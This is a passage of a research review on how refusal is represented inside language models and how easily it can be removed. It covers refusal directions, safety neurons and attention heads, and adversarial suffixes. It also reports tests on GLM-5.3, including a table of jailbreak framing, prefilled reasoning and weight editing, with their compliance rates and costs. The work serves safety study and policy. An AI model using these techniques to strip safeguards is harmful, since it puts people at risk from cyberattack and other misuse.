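Models refuse harmful requests, but they also refuse questions that lack necessary information, tasks they cannot do and requests that treat them as human. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate difference in means for each of 11 such categories in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, an angle of about 53 to 66 degrees. The directions clearly differ, but they are much more similar than two random directions, which would be almost perpendicular in so large a space.

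Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the models refused. As the researchers increased the strength, the models refused more harmful and harmless requests alike, and at the strength reported for Gemma, it refused at least 92% of both. The wording of the refusals differed more between directions. The direction from requests that treat the model as human produced replies about not being human, while the direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

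*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar effect on the reasons models give for refusing. Adding a direction specific to refusals for lack of knowledge made models talk more about not knowing, and adding one specific to safety refusals made them talk more about safety. The resulting increase in refusal rates varied considerably between model families.

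Erasing directions separates the categories more clearly than adding directions does. Joad and colleagues tested erasure on the same set of requests and found that erasing most single-category directions removed only a small share of refusals, while erasing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 categories removed 70% to 87%, depending on the model. They conclude that refusals share a large component and also have smaller, specialised ones.

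Their results for safety refusals are hard to reconcile. They write that erasing the safety-refusal direction made refusals of harmful requests collapse, while a third to a half of refusals in the non-safety categories remained. Yet on the common set, erasing the same direction removed between 2% and 14% of refusals. Both could be true if the common set contained few ordinary safety requests. Otherwise, the low figures conflict with the strong effect Arditi and colleagues found in similar models.

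*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Erasing one direction was enough to suppress the refusals that safety training produces, but even a five-dimensional set of directions could not reliably control refusal in general. A single direction therefore explains refusals of the harmful requests that Arditi and colleagues studied much better than it explains refusal in general.

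### Harmfulness and refusal

Arditi and colleagues named their direction for its effect and did not claim to know what it represents. They said it might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing that people could put into words. They found it by comparing harmful requests, which models usually refuse, with harmless ones, which models usually answer. In such data, harmfulness and refusal almost always occur together.

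Jailbreaks can separate refusal from harmfulness, because a successful jailbreak gets an answer to a request that is still harmful. Arditi and colleagues added an adversarial suffix to harmful requests in the smallest Qwen model and found that activation along the refusal direction fell to about the level seen with harmless requests. Random suffixes of the same length did not have this effect. With the adversarial suffix, the eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction attended to the suffix instead of the request. The experiment covered only one suffix on one model, and its result seemed to contradict a 2023 finding by Zou and colleagues that such suffixes largely did not affect a direction for harmfulness.

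The two findings are compatible if they concern different signals. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of this by comparing activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token before the answer, which comes at the end of the formatting markers that chat software adds to the request. The model has read the whole request by both points, but it does further computation between them.

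The most informative cases were mistakes, in which a model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last token of the request, the activations in these cases grouped by whether the request was harmful. Just before the response, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse.

Another possible explanation for this pattern is that the model changed its assessment of the request between the two points. To test this, the researchers asked after each request whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual link between harm and refusal, because "No" now means that the request is harmless. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it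 at "No". Without the extra question, adding either direction made models refuse.

The test supports the claim about harmfulness better than the claim about refusal. If the harmfulness direction merely produced refusals, it should not produce "Certainly". The unchanged "No" may mean that the refusal direction did not affect the model's assessment of harm, as Zhao and colleagues believe, but a direction that promotes negative replies would also produce "No", whatever the assessment.

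*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) identifies a problem with measuring harmfulness at the last token of an instruction. In that study, 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. The last token accounted for the harmfulness direction's readings in 71 of 75 runs, so the direction may partly have reflected how the instructions ended. The "Certainly" test is less vulnerable to this problem, since a signal for sentence endings should not change a model's answer about harm.

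Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal without reversing the harmfulness signal, and that training a model to accept harmful requests leaves the harmfulness signal almost unchanged. Cao and colleagues' probes gave a similar result for models fine-tuned on harmless data. So refusal training seems to connect a representation of harm to a decision to decline, and attacks can break that connection without removing the representation. Some later work tries to strengthen the connection. *HARC* (2026), for example, trains the harmfulness and refusal directions to move together.

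Zhao and colleagues also used the surviving signal to build a filter that detects harmful prompts from the model's own activations. On prompts that had persuaded a Qwen2 model to comply, the filter was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

### Larger and newer models

Arditi and colleagues warned that their result might not hold for untested models, especially larger ones. Three later papers address this. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) reports that erasing one direction in Qwen 3 models gave attack success rates of 73% to 80% in the smallest model but less than 25% in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (Shi, Chen and Shen, 2026) reports that edits to a model with 320 billion parameters reduced refusals by 41 to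 89 percentage points on seven benchmarks, although some refusals in a few categories survived every edit tried. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compares five newer models with their predecessors and reports no uniform trend. After direction-based edits, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point lower than its predecessor's to 37 points higher.

Size alone cannot explain these results, since the 320-billion-parameter model lost most of its refusals while much smaller ones kept theirs. Training and architecture probably matter too, but the models differ in too many ways to say how much each contributes. The studies also used different judges and test requests, so their percentages are not directly comparable. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model will resist such an edit just because it is larger or newer than one that did not.

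## Whether neurons, attention heads and directions point to the same place

The searches for weights and directions do not establish which components produce refusals. Other researchers have examined MLP neurons and attention heads. If refusal has a definite location, these searches should find parts that work together.

### Restoring safe answers through a few neurons

Most studies of refusal make a safe model unsafe. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead tried to make less safe models behave safely by changing a small share of their neurons.

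The study used a form of activation patching. In this method, a researcher runs a model under two conditions that lead to different behaviour, copies some activations from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second run's behaviour changes to match the first. If copying a few activations turns a harmful answer into a refusal, those activations affect whether the model refuses.

The two runs in activation patching usually have different prompts, and the researcher looks only at the next token. Chen and colleagues instead patched between two models, and they repeated the process for every token because safety depends on the whole answer. They ran a safety-trained model on the text so far and recorded the activations of the chosen neurons. They then ran a less safe model on the same text with those activations copied in, let it produce one token, added that token to the text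 and repeated both runs.

The researchers prepared the models themselves. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B to follow instructions, then trained them again on preferred and rejected answers to harmful requests. To choose neurons, they ran the models from before and after this second stage on the same text and gave each neuron a change score:

change score = √(average of (activation after safety training − activation before it)²)

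They patched the 20,000 highest-scoring neurons, 2.9% to 5.7% of the total depending on the model. The table gives a separate model's average harm ratings for the answers, where lower is safer.

| Model | Pretrained | Pretrained, patched | Instruction-tuned | Instruction-tuned, patched | Safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.2 | −7.2 | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 |
| Mistral 7B | −1.6 | −9.4 | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 |
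| Gemma 7B | 1.1 | −8.1 | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 |

Chen and colleagues report that patching the instruction-tuned models recovered over 90% of the safety-trained models' performance. This figure seems to be the ratio of the two scores, which overstates the effect in models that were already fairly safe. Patching recovered all of the improvement from safety training in Llama 2, 97% of it in Mistral and 81% in Gemma. On two other collections of harmful prompts, it recovered between 71% and 82%. These are still large effects, and patching the same number of random neurons in each layer had no effect.

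Patching also closed about two-thirds of the gap between the pretrained and safety-trained models. Chen and colleagues conclude that safety neurons already exist in pretrained models, which learn to use them during safety training. The result supports part of this conclusion, because the pretrained models could already turn the copied activations into safer text. But the safety-trained model supplied those activations at every token, so the experiment does not show that a pretrained model could have produced them.

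The training method also shaped the result. To keep each neuron's role the same across models, Chen and colleagues used a light form of training that only rescales the activations of MLP neurons. Any change in behaviour therefore had to come from rescaling those activations, so the study could not have traced it to attention weights. The researchers acknowledge that developers often train all of a model's weights and that the effect on safety neurons is unknown.

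Even a perfect recovery would not show where the model makes its decision. A neuron's activation depends on what the model computed before it, so copying that activation can also transfer a decision that earlier attention heads contributed to.

### Attention heads as a bottleneck

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, examined those heads. They disabled one head at a time and compared the model's probabilities for the next token with and without it:

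importance of a head = *D*(probabilities with the head ‖ probabilities without it)

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The researchers reasoned that a safety-trained model nearly always starts to refuse a harmful request, so a large change probably moves it towards answering. Like the scores for single weights, this score only identifies candidates for testing.

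For each harmful request, the researchers disabled the attention head with the highest score. This raised the average attack success rate of the Llama 2 7B chat model from 0.04 to 0.64, and that of Vicuna 7B, another model built on Llama 2, from 0.27 to 0.55. A single head contains about 0.006% of the model's parameters. Disabling heads chosen for a whole set of requests had a similar effect on the Llama 2 model and lowered its scores on five general tests only slightly.

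Zhou and colleagues also disabled each of the model's 1,024 heads in turn and found that only a few mattered much for safety. This is a better control than a random sample because it covers every head.

The effect depended heavily on how the researchers disabled a head. One method makes the head attend equally to all the text so far, so it still produces output but can no longer pick out particular words. The other shrinks the head's output almost to nothing. For heads chosen over a whole set of requests, equal attention raised attack success by 0.58 to 0.72, while shrinking the output raised it by at most 0.03. Shrinking worked better when the researchers chose heads separately for each request, but still less well than equal attention.

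Zhou and colleagues take the greater damage from blurring a head's attention as a sign that safety heads extract crucial information from the request. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that refusal resides in those heads, because silencing a head should then do at least as much damage. Perhaps blurring makes a head pass a misleading average of the request to later layers, whereas other heads can supply the information that is missing when a head is silenced.

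In another experiment, the researchers replaced the safety-trained model's attention weights with those of the pretrained model and kept everything else. The combined model was almost as safe as the safety-trained one. Refusals therefore depended little on the changes that safety training had made to the attention weights, even though disabling a single attention head could break refusals.

The likely explanation is a bottleneck, a part of the model that information has to pass through on its way to the answer. Pretraining produces heads that carry information about the request, and refusal training teaches the rest of the model to use it. Consistent with this, Zhou and colleagues found considerable overlap between the most important heads in Llama 2 chat and Vicuna, two models fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained model. A bottleneck can be essential to refusing even if it doesn't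 contain the rule that harmful requests should be refused.

### How the levels may connect

*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) relates attention heads and neurons to the refusal direction by scoring how strongly each one's output points along it. The paper argues that neurons cannot directly detect which word is harmful, because an MLP neuron works at only one position, so they must transform and stabilise safety signals already in the residual stream.

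This is slightly overstated, since a neuron at the position of the word "bomb" can respond to that word. But whether a request is harmful usually depends on several words, and attention has to carry information about them to the position where the answer begins.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) also uses the refusal direction to find important heads, and reports that safety depends on a small subset of them. It argues that successful jailbreaks often bypass or suppress these heads. This fits Arditi and colleagues' experiment, in which an adversarial suffix drew the attention of key heads away from the request.

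Together, these results suggest a route in which heads gather information about the request, neurons process it, and the refusal direction carries the result to later layers. The agreement partly results from the method, because both papers choose components by their relation to the same direction. The results of Chen and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues are more independent, because they chose components by other means. But they studied neurons and heads separately, so their results cannot show that the two form one route.

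### Parts that serve both safety and general ability

A part of the model on this route can also have other functions. Chen and colleagues repeated their search after training models to be more helpful, to reason better or to extract information. In Llama 2, the neurons that changed most for safety were largely the same ones that changed most for helpfulness, while the other skills involved different neurons.

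The researchers then patched about 15,000 neurons involved in both safety and helpfulness. In all three model families, copying these neurons' activations from a helpfulness-trained model into a safety-trained one made the safety-trained model more helpful and less safe. Copying them in the other direction made the helpfulness-trained model safer and less helpful. The same neurons therefore contributed to both behaviours, at different levels of activation.

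Ponkshe and colleagues, whose work on weight changes cast doubt on separate safety directions, tested this more broadly. They compared the main directions of change produced by safety training, harmful training and mathematics training. Their overlap score runs from 0, when every direction in one set is perpendicular to every direction in the other, to 1, when the sets coincide. A floor and a wall, for instance, share one of their two dimensions, so they score 0.5.

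The overlap between safety training and harmful training was never the greatest. It should have been if safety had its own directions, because the two push a model's safety in opposite ways. The greatest overlap was between harmful training and mathematics in models that had gone through full alignment training, and between safety training and mathematics in models trained only on safe answers.

Ponkshe and colleagues found a similar pattern in activations. They ran 5,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 harmful prompts from each of two collections through several models. The activations from the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from mathematics.

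These results are compatible with the finding that erasing one direction stops most refusals, because the experiments measured different things. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the directions that account for most of the change or variation. Suppose two sets of activations each vary along 100 perpendicular directions and share 99 of them. Their overlap is 0.99, yet the remaining direction could still control refusal. Ponkshe and colleagues also recorded activations at the last token the model generated, whereas Arditi and colleagues used activations from just before the answer. High overlap is therefore evidence against a large region devoted to safety, but it doesn't rule out one influential direction.

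*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) suggests that safety directions may exist but be hard to find in raw activations. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Under its assumptions, searching these features can recover the safety directions almost exactly, while searching the raw activations always leaves some error. But the proof assumes that a fixed set of safety-relevant features exists, which is the point in dispute.

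The amount of overlap probably also differs between models. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tested unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model, on different models using the same data and methods. Models that represented different things more separately kept more of their other knowledge. If removing refusals works similarly, the damage to a model's other abilities will depend on the model as well as the method.

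### The requests used for the search

Chen and colleagues trained their models five times with different random seeds and found over 95% agreement on the safety neurons. This shows that the result does not depend on chance events in training, but it provides little evidence on whether other harmful requests would lead to the same neurons.

Li and colleagues tested that with SafeNeuron, a different neuron-level method, in their comparison of ten sets of requests. Depending on the model, 48% to 62% of the neurons found with any set were found with all ten. After they excluded neurons that also mattered for ordinary tasks, agreement fell to between 14% and 19%.

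Even these figures depend on how similar the sets are. Nine of the ten came from one source and had nearly identical content. Agreement on Llama 3 8B fell by only 3.3% when Li and colleagues added one of those nine last, but by 23.7% when they added the tenth set last. A researcher who draws every sample from one collection could easily conclude that the search has found a stable group in the model, when the result reflects the similarity of the samples.

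Searches for whole layers worked no better. Li and colleagues tested a published method that first finds the range of layers where harmful and harmless requests begin to diverge, then narrows that range. The first step gave consistent results across ten sets, but Li and colleagues could not reproduce the second step or identify a specific group of safety layers. Harmful requests may therefore become distinguishable from harmless ones at a consistent depth without any definite group of layers being responsible for refusals.

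### What random controls can miss

Researchers often compare the parts they locate with random parts of the same size. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows how this comparison can mislead. Wang and Veitch studied truthfulness in a model with 7 billion parameters, using probes to select 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. A simple edit to the selected heads made answers more truthful, while the same kind of edit to random heads often had no noticeable effect. By the usual standard, this was strong evidence that the selected heads were special.

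Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each group of heads. With these edits, editing a random group often worked as well as editing the selected one, and about as well as training the whole model. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were just as effective. None of the five had looked promising in the probe results.

This weakens the random control in Chen and colleagues' study. Copying activations into random neurons had no effect, but other values might have had one. Deletion experiments are less affected by this problem, because a deletion can only disturb existing behaviour and cannot write a new one into an unrelated part, as an optimised edit can. So Zhou and colleagues' test of every head is still good evidence that few heads are critical when disabled in that way.

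Random controls are also weak because most randomly chosen parts of a model matter little for any task. Removing a located part can easily reduce refusals more than removing random parts does, even if the located part is not specific to safety. Some small parts matter for nearly every task, and damaging one of them would stop refusals along with much else. A stricter comparison would use parts that are equally important for ordinary tasks. Few studies do this, so researchers have to rely on utility tests to rule out general damage, and these tests can rule it out only for the abilities they cover.

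### Finding a fact and changing it

The gap between locating a behaviour and changing it became clear in earlier work on facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. To trace where the model holds the location of the Space Needle, for example, they added noise to the name so that the model could no longer answer "Seattle". They then restored activations from a normal run, a few layers at a time, and measured the recovery:

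tracing effect = *p*(correct answer | noisy name, some activations restored) − *p*(correct answer | noisy name)

Next, they edited the MLP weights to replace each fact with a false one. Across 652 facts, edit success was almost unrelated to the size of the tracing effect in the edited layer. If location mattered, edits should have worked best where those effects were largest. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Average scores were above 96% in every layer tested except the last.

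Hase and colleagues also tested erasing a fact, which is closer to removing refusals than replacing a fact is, along with three other kinds of edit and several editing methods. Tracing never explained more than another 3.2% of the variation in edit success. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that accumulates in others. Tracing identifies the parts a model uses in a normal run, which need not be the parts where an edit can change the result.

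These were short factual statements in an older model, and refusal may work differently. Later research suggests that location does matter for some purposes. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose in advance where information would be stored, which is usually uncertain. They trained models on invented people's personal details, and training on each group of profiles could change only a random 5% of the eligible weights.

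The researchers then used several unlearning methods to remove the personal details and scored how well each method targeted the right weights, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect targeting. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored only 0.515, although it suppressed the answers well. A simple method that was given the location of the right weights scored 0.915. After further training on other people's details, the models edited using that information revealed the fewest deleted addresses. For phone and licence numbers, however, one existing method did equally well.

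So it may be possible to hide information without knowing where a model stores it, but knowing the location can help to erase it durably. The experiment had a true location to find because the researchers had created one. Ordinary training doesn't restrict where a model stores information, and Boglioni and colleagues warn that what a model learns this way may not be very localised.

A correct location may also become outdated. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports that further training drastically changes the circuits, or groups of connected parts, behind skills that depend mainly on attention. Circuits for factual knowledge, which lie mostly in the MLPs, are more stable. If refusal heads change like the heads behind attention-based skills, a developer who locates them before fine-tuning could protect the wrong ones afterwards.

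### Backup pathways

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled an attention layer during factual recall, other parts of the model compensated. It raises the question of whether the layer that normally produces the answer or the parts that compensate should be considered responsible for it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation across several models and on ordinary text, even when researchers disabled individual attention heads, though the repair was noisy and incomplete.

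Some apparent repair may instead come from counterweights, parts that already oppose the main signal in the intact model. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) found them in a task where the model works out which of two people a sentence refers to. Suppose the main part adds 5 to an answer's score and a counterweight, responding to it, subtracts 2, for a total of 3. Removing the main part also stops the counterweight's response, so both contributions fall to 0. The total drops by 3 instead of 5, which looks like repair although no backup has taken over.

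The distinction matters for refusals because a real backup could keep a model refusing after it loses its main mechanism, while a counterweight would only make the loss look smaller. None of these three papers studied refusal. The best hint of a backup for refusal is still that Llama 2's system prompt restored many refusals after Arditi and colleagues had erased the refusal direction.

### Small edits without a safety module

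Studies of weights, neurons, heads and directions locate safety in different parts of a model, but they all find that changing a small part can greatly change how often the model answers harmful requests. They also suggest that refusal training relies heavily on parts that serve other purposes or existed before it.

These findings fit together if refusal depends on a combined signal. For example, a model might refuse when the signal reaches 10 and have 24 parts that each add 0.5, for a total of 12. Removing any five lowers the signal to 9.5, and the refusals stop. Two researchers could remove different sets of five and both succeed, although neither set contains the whole refusal mechanism. In real models, a few heads matter far more than the rest, but the same reasoning applies. The size of a successful edit depends on how far the signal exceeds the threshold and how many routes it can take,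 so it does not show how much of the model takes part in refusing.

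## What has been observed in released open-weight models

Most of the models in these experiments are too small or too old to be much help with a serious crime. In 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released two far more capable open-weight models, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. Government institutes, a security firm and a competitor have each tested at least one of them, so there is unusually good evidence about how well their refusals hold up outside a research project.

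### What CAISI measured in GLM-5.2

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. In cybersecurity, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic had released four months earlier.

CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a plainly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI also gave it ten tasks that stated no malicious purpose, asking it to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack, called an exploit. It never refused. Security professionals also write exploits to find out how serious a flaw is, so refusing every such task would be a mistake, but an attacker can get this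 help by leaving out the motive.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison, but much more often than the American ones.

CAISI describes these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because they cover prompting alone. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can also edit out its refusals, and CAISI did not test a version edited in this way. If a model complied with 10% of harmful requests under the best known prompt and 95% after an edit, the 10% figure would be a correct lower bound but would greatly understate what a determined person could get from the model.

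The missing test probably matters more for biology than for cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 did not refuse the exploit tasks, so refusals cannot have much lowered its score on such tasks, which was 21.4%, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The biology test recorded whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. It therefore gives no estimate of how useful the model would be to someone who had removed its refusals.

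### The delayed release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it wanted two more weeks to test it and strengthen its safeguards. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use it, in controlled environments. The weights appeared on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

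*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. It also lists the protections Z.ai said it had added, which were screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training the model to reject malicious tasks.

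Only the last of these comes with a downloaded copy. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

The delay could still have helped defenders. Z.ai said its models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, some of them in the Linux kernel, and the selected partners had two weeks to look for more before everyone else got the model. That is not long, since maintainers have to write a fix and users then have to install it.

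Z.ai states in its description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, that it has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from later training. The company had trained the model to find vulnerabilities, but its hacking skills developed faster than expected, with the largest gains in exploiting flaws. A developer may therefore learn only late in development that a model needs stronger safeguards than its predecessor.

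### How well GLM-5.3's refusals held

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. It called the model "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date", but also found it clearly weaker than the best American models. According to the summary in *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), GLM-5.3 was about four months behind on a combined measure. On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it scored 61.1%, while the best American model scored 100%. On another exploit test, the scores were 9.4% and 44.4%.

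On 29 September, Anthropic published a more alarming report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). It compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and released only to trusted defenders because of its hacking ability. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

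The two assessments disagree less than they seem to. CAISI gave credit for partial progress and counted the best of three attempts, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits. CAISI also compared GLM-5.3 with the best American result, and Anthropic compared it with a model that was five months old, so GLM-5.3 could match the leading model from April and still be well behind the best one in September.

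Anthropic then tried to get past GLM-5.3's refusals in a simulated setting. Vonk gives the results, with 50 runs for each variant.

| Method | GLM-5.3 complied | Claude, through Anthropic's service |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting the task as a security exercise | 64% | Refused |
| Writing the start of the model's reasoning for it | 92% | Not possible |
| Editing the weights to remove refusals | 100% | Not possible |

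If each percentage comes from 50 runs, the true rate could be from about 50% to 76% for the first method and as low as about 94% for the third. The ranking is still fairly clear. The weakest method needed no access to the weights, which fits CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused mainly when a request sounded malicious.

The edit took about 2,200 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and cost roughly $4,400. Before the edit, the model had refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests in a separate test. Afterwards it refused 2% to 12%, and its score on science questions did not fall. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team could do the same for about $1,200. Arditi and colleagues had found the same pattern in much smaller models when they erased the refusal direction.

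A few thousand dollars is trivial for a criminal group or a state, but it would put off many individuals. So would the hardware, since GLM-5.3 needs a data-centre machine. However, people can rent these machines, and once one person has paid for the edit, anyone can download the result. According to Vonk, modified versions were online within days of the release.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and does not release its models' weights. As Vonk points out, a report on the dangers of a cheap, downloadable rival suits Anthropic's commercial interests, and the report ends with a request that governments test GLM-5.3's successors. This is a reason to check which of the report's claims other sources support.

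The claims about hacking ability have a good deal of support. Besides CAISI, the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the model completed three of them at least once, which was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model but still behind the leading models. The exact refusal rates after the edit come from Anthropic alone, but they are what one would expect from the earlier research.

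Fasano and colleagues write that the attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models, but two of the three were impossible because Anthropic controls access to the model. The comparison shows that keeping weights private protects a model, but not whether Claude's refusals would survive the same edit. Nothing in the research on other models suggests that they would.

### The safety gap

A model that stops refusing is only as dangerous as its abilities allow. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, combine the two factors in one number. They work at FAR.AI, a research organisation that studies AI safety, and define

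effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The safety gap is the increase in the product of a model's accuracy and compliance after someone removes its safeguards. Accuracy is the share of questions on a hazardous subject that the model answers correctly, and compliance is the share of dangerous requests that it agrees to answer.

Here are two invented models. They refuse equally often, but one knows more than the other.

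| | Accuracy | Compliance before → after | Capability before → after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 0.7 | 0.05 → 0.9 | 0.035 → 0.63 | 0.595 |
| Smaller model | 0.4 | 0.05 → 0.9 | 0.02 → 0.36 | 0.34 |

Both models look almost harmless with their refusals in place, and they differ by only 0.015. The difference grows to 0.27 when the refusals are removed, so a test of the released versions would miss most of it.

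Dombrowski and colleagues measured the gap in Llama 3 models with 1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They tested accuracy with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. To test compliance, they took the questions that a safety classifier had marked as dangerous and rewrote them as open-ended requests. They removed safeguards either by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers or by suppressing the activations related to refusal.

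Larger models were more accurate. The original models tended to refuse the dangerous requests, while the modified ones usually complied. The safety gap therefore grew with model size.

The finding mainly shows that larger models answer more accurately, and it does not mean that their refusals are weaker. If compliance goes from nearly 0 to nearly 1 in every model, the gap is roughly equal to accuracy, which rises with size.

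Multiplying accuracy by compliance is also valid only if the model is equally likely to comply whether or not it knows the answer. With an accuracy of 0.7 and a compliance of 0.5, the product is 0.35, but the share of questions that the model both answers and gets right could be anything from 0.2 to 0.5, depending on which ones it refuses. This range narrows when compliance is high. With the same accuracy and a compliance of 0.9, it is 0.6 to 0.7.

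The measure of accuracy is a larger weakness. Each question has four options, so a model with no relevant knowledge would score about 0.25 by chance. At 90% compliance, its effective dangerous capability would be 0.225. Choosing the right option is also much easier than guiding someone through laboratory work. The safety gap is useful for comparing models or versions of a model, but it does not measure the probability that someone will succeed in causing harm.

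### Counting modified models

Hugging Face is the largest platform for sharing open-weight models. In July, it hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) likewise puts the number of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards in the thousands.

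These figures show that removing refusals has become routine, but they are much weaker evidence of how many dangerous models exist. Uploaders choose the tags themselves, and nobody has to check that an edit worked. One uploader's claim that a modified GLM-5.3 refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests is based on that uploader's own tests. People also tend to upload the same edited model in several compressed formats, and each upload adds to the count. An edited version of a small model from 2023 counts as much as an edited GLM-5.3, although the small model's safety gap is probably tiny.

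The count is also too low because it leaves out models on other sites, models not labelled as edited, and models that people edit but keep private. The last group may matter most, since someone planning a serious attack has little reason to publish the tools.

Counts of models and downloads do not show what people do with the models. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. One person may download a model many times, and a single copy on a server may have thousands of users. Developers cannot see what any of these people ask. Casper and colleagues count this lack of information about use among the main obstacles to weighing the harms and benefits of open models.

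The evidence of harm is firmer for modified image models. Casper and colleagues, citing the Internet Watch Foundation and others, report that these models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Investigators can find and examine the images. Text models are harder to study this way because a phishing email or a piece of malicious code rarely shows which model helped write it.

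### What a hosting platform can prohibit

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals will do these things on request but, as Stokel-Walker notes, it may not have been designed for them.

Hugging Face has removed at least one such model, a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had explicitly marketed for offensive cyber operations. It took the model down in early October 2026. Other models from the same uploader stayed up, including another GLM-5.3 without refusals, whose files people could access after accepting certain conditions. Models that other uploaders advertised for attacks also stayed up. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one and not the others.

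The policy is difficult to enforce partly because it depends on purpose, which a model's file does not contain. Two uploads can have identical weights but different descriptions, one mentioning attacks and the other research. If the platform removes only the first, uploaders will learn to describe their models as research, and the models will remain available.

The platform could instead prohibit models that comply with too many harmful requests. That rule would be harder to evade, but it would also cover the modified models that safety researchers make for their own tests, and models that have only been pretrained, which were never trained to refuse and which researchers use constantly. The platform would also have to test thousands of uploads with methods that, as Wan and colleagues found, can give conflicting results about which of two models is more vulnerable.

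As a compromise, platforms could host such models but limit who can download them. Asking users to accept conditions on a web page is a weak limit, and checking their identity or affiliation would be a stronger one. None of this would stop a capable attacker, who can make the edit privately. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts this but told Stokel-Walker that there is a difference between criminals removing safeguards themselves and a platform distributing the results to everyone. Taking models down could still deter people who would not pay for the edit or do not know how to make it.

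### The dispute over open releases

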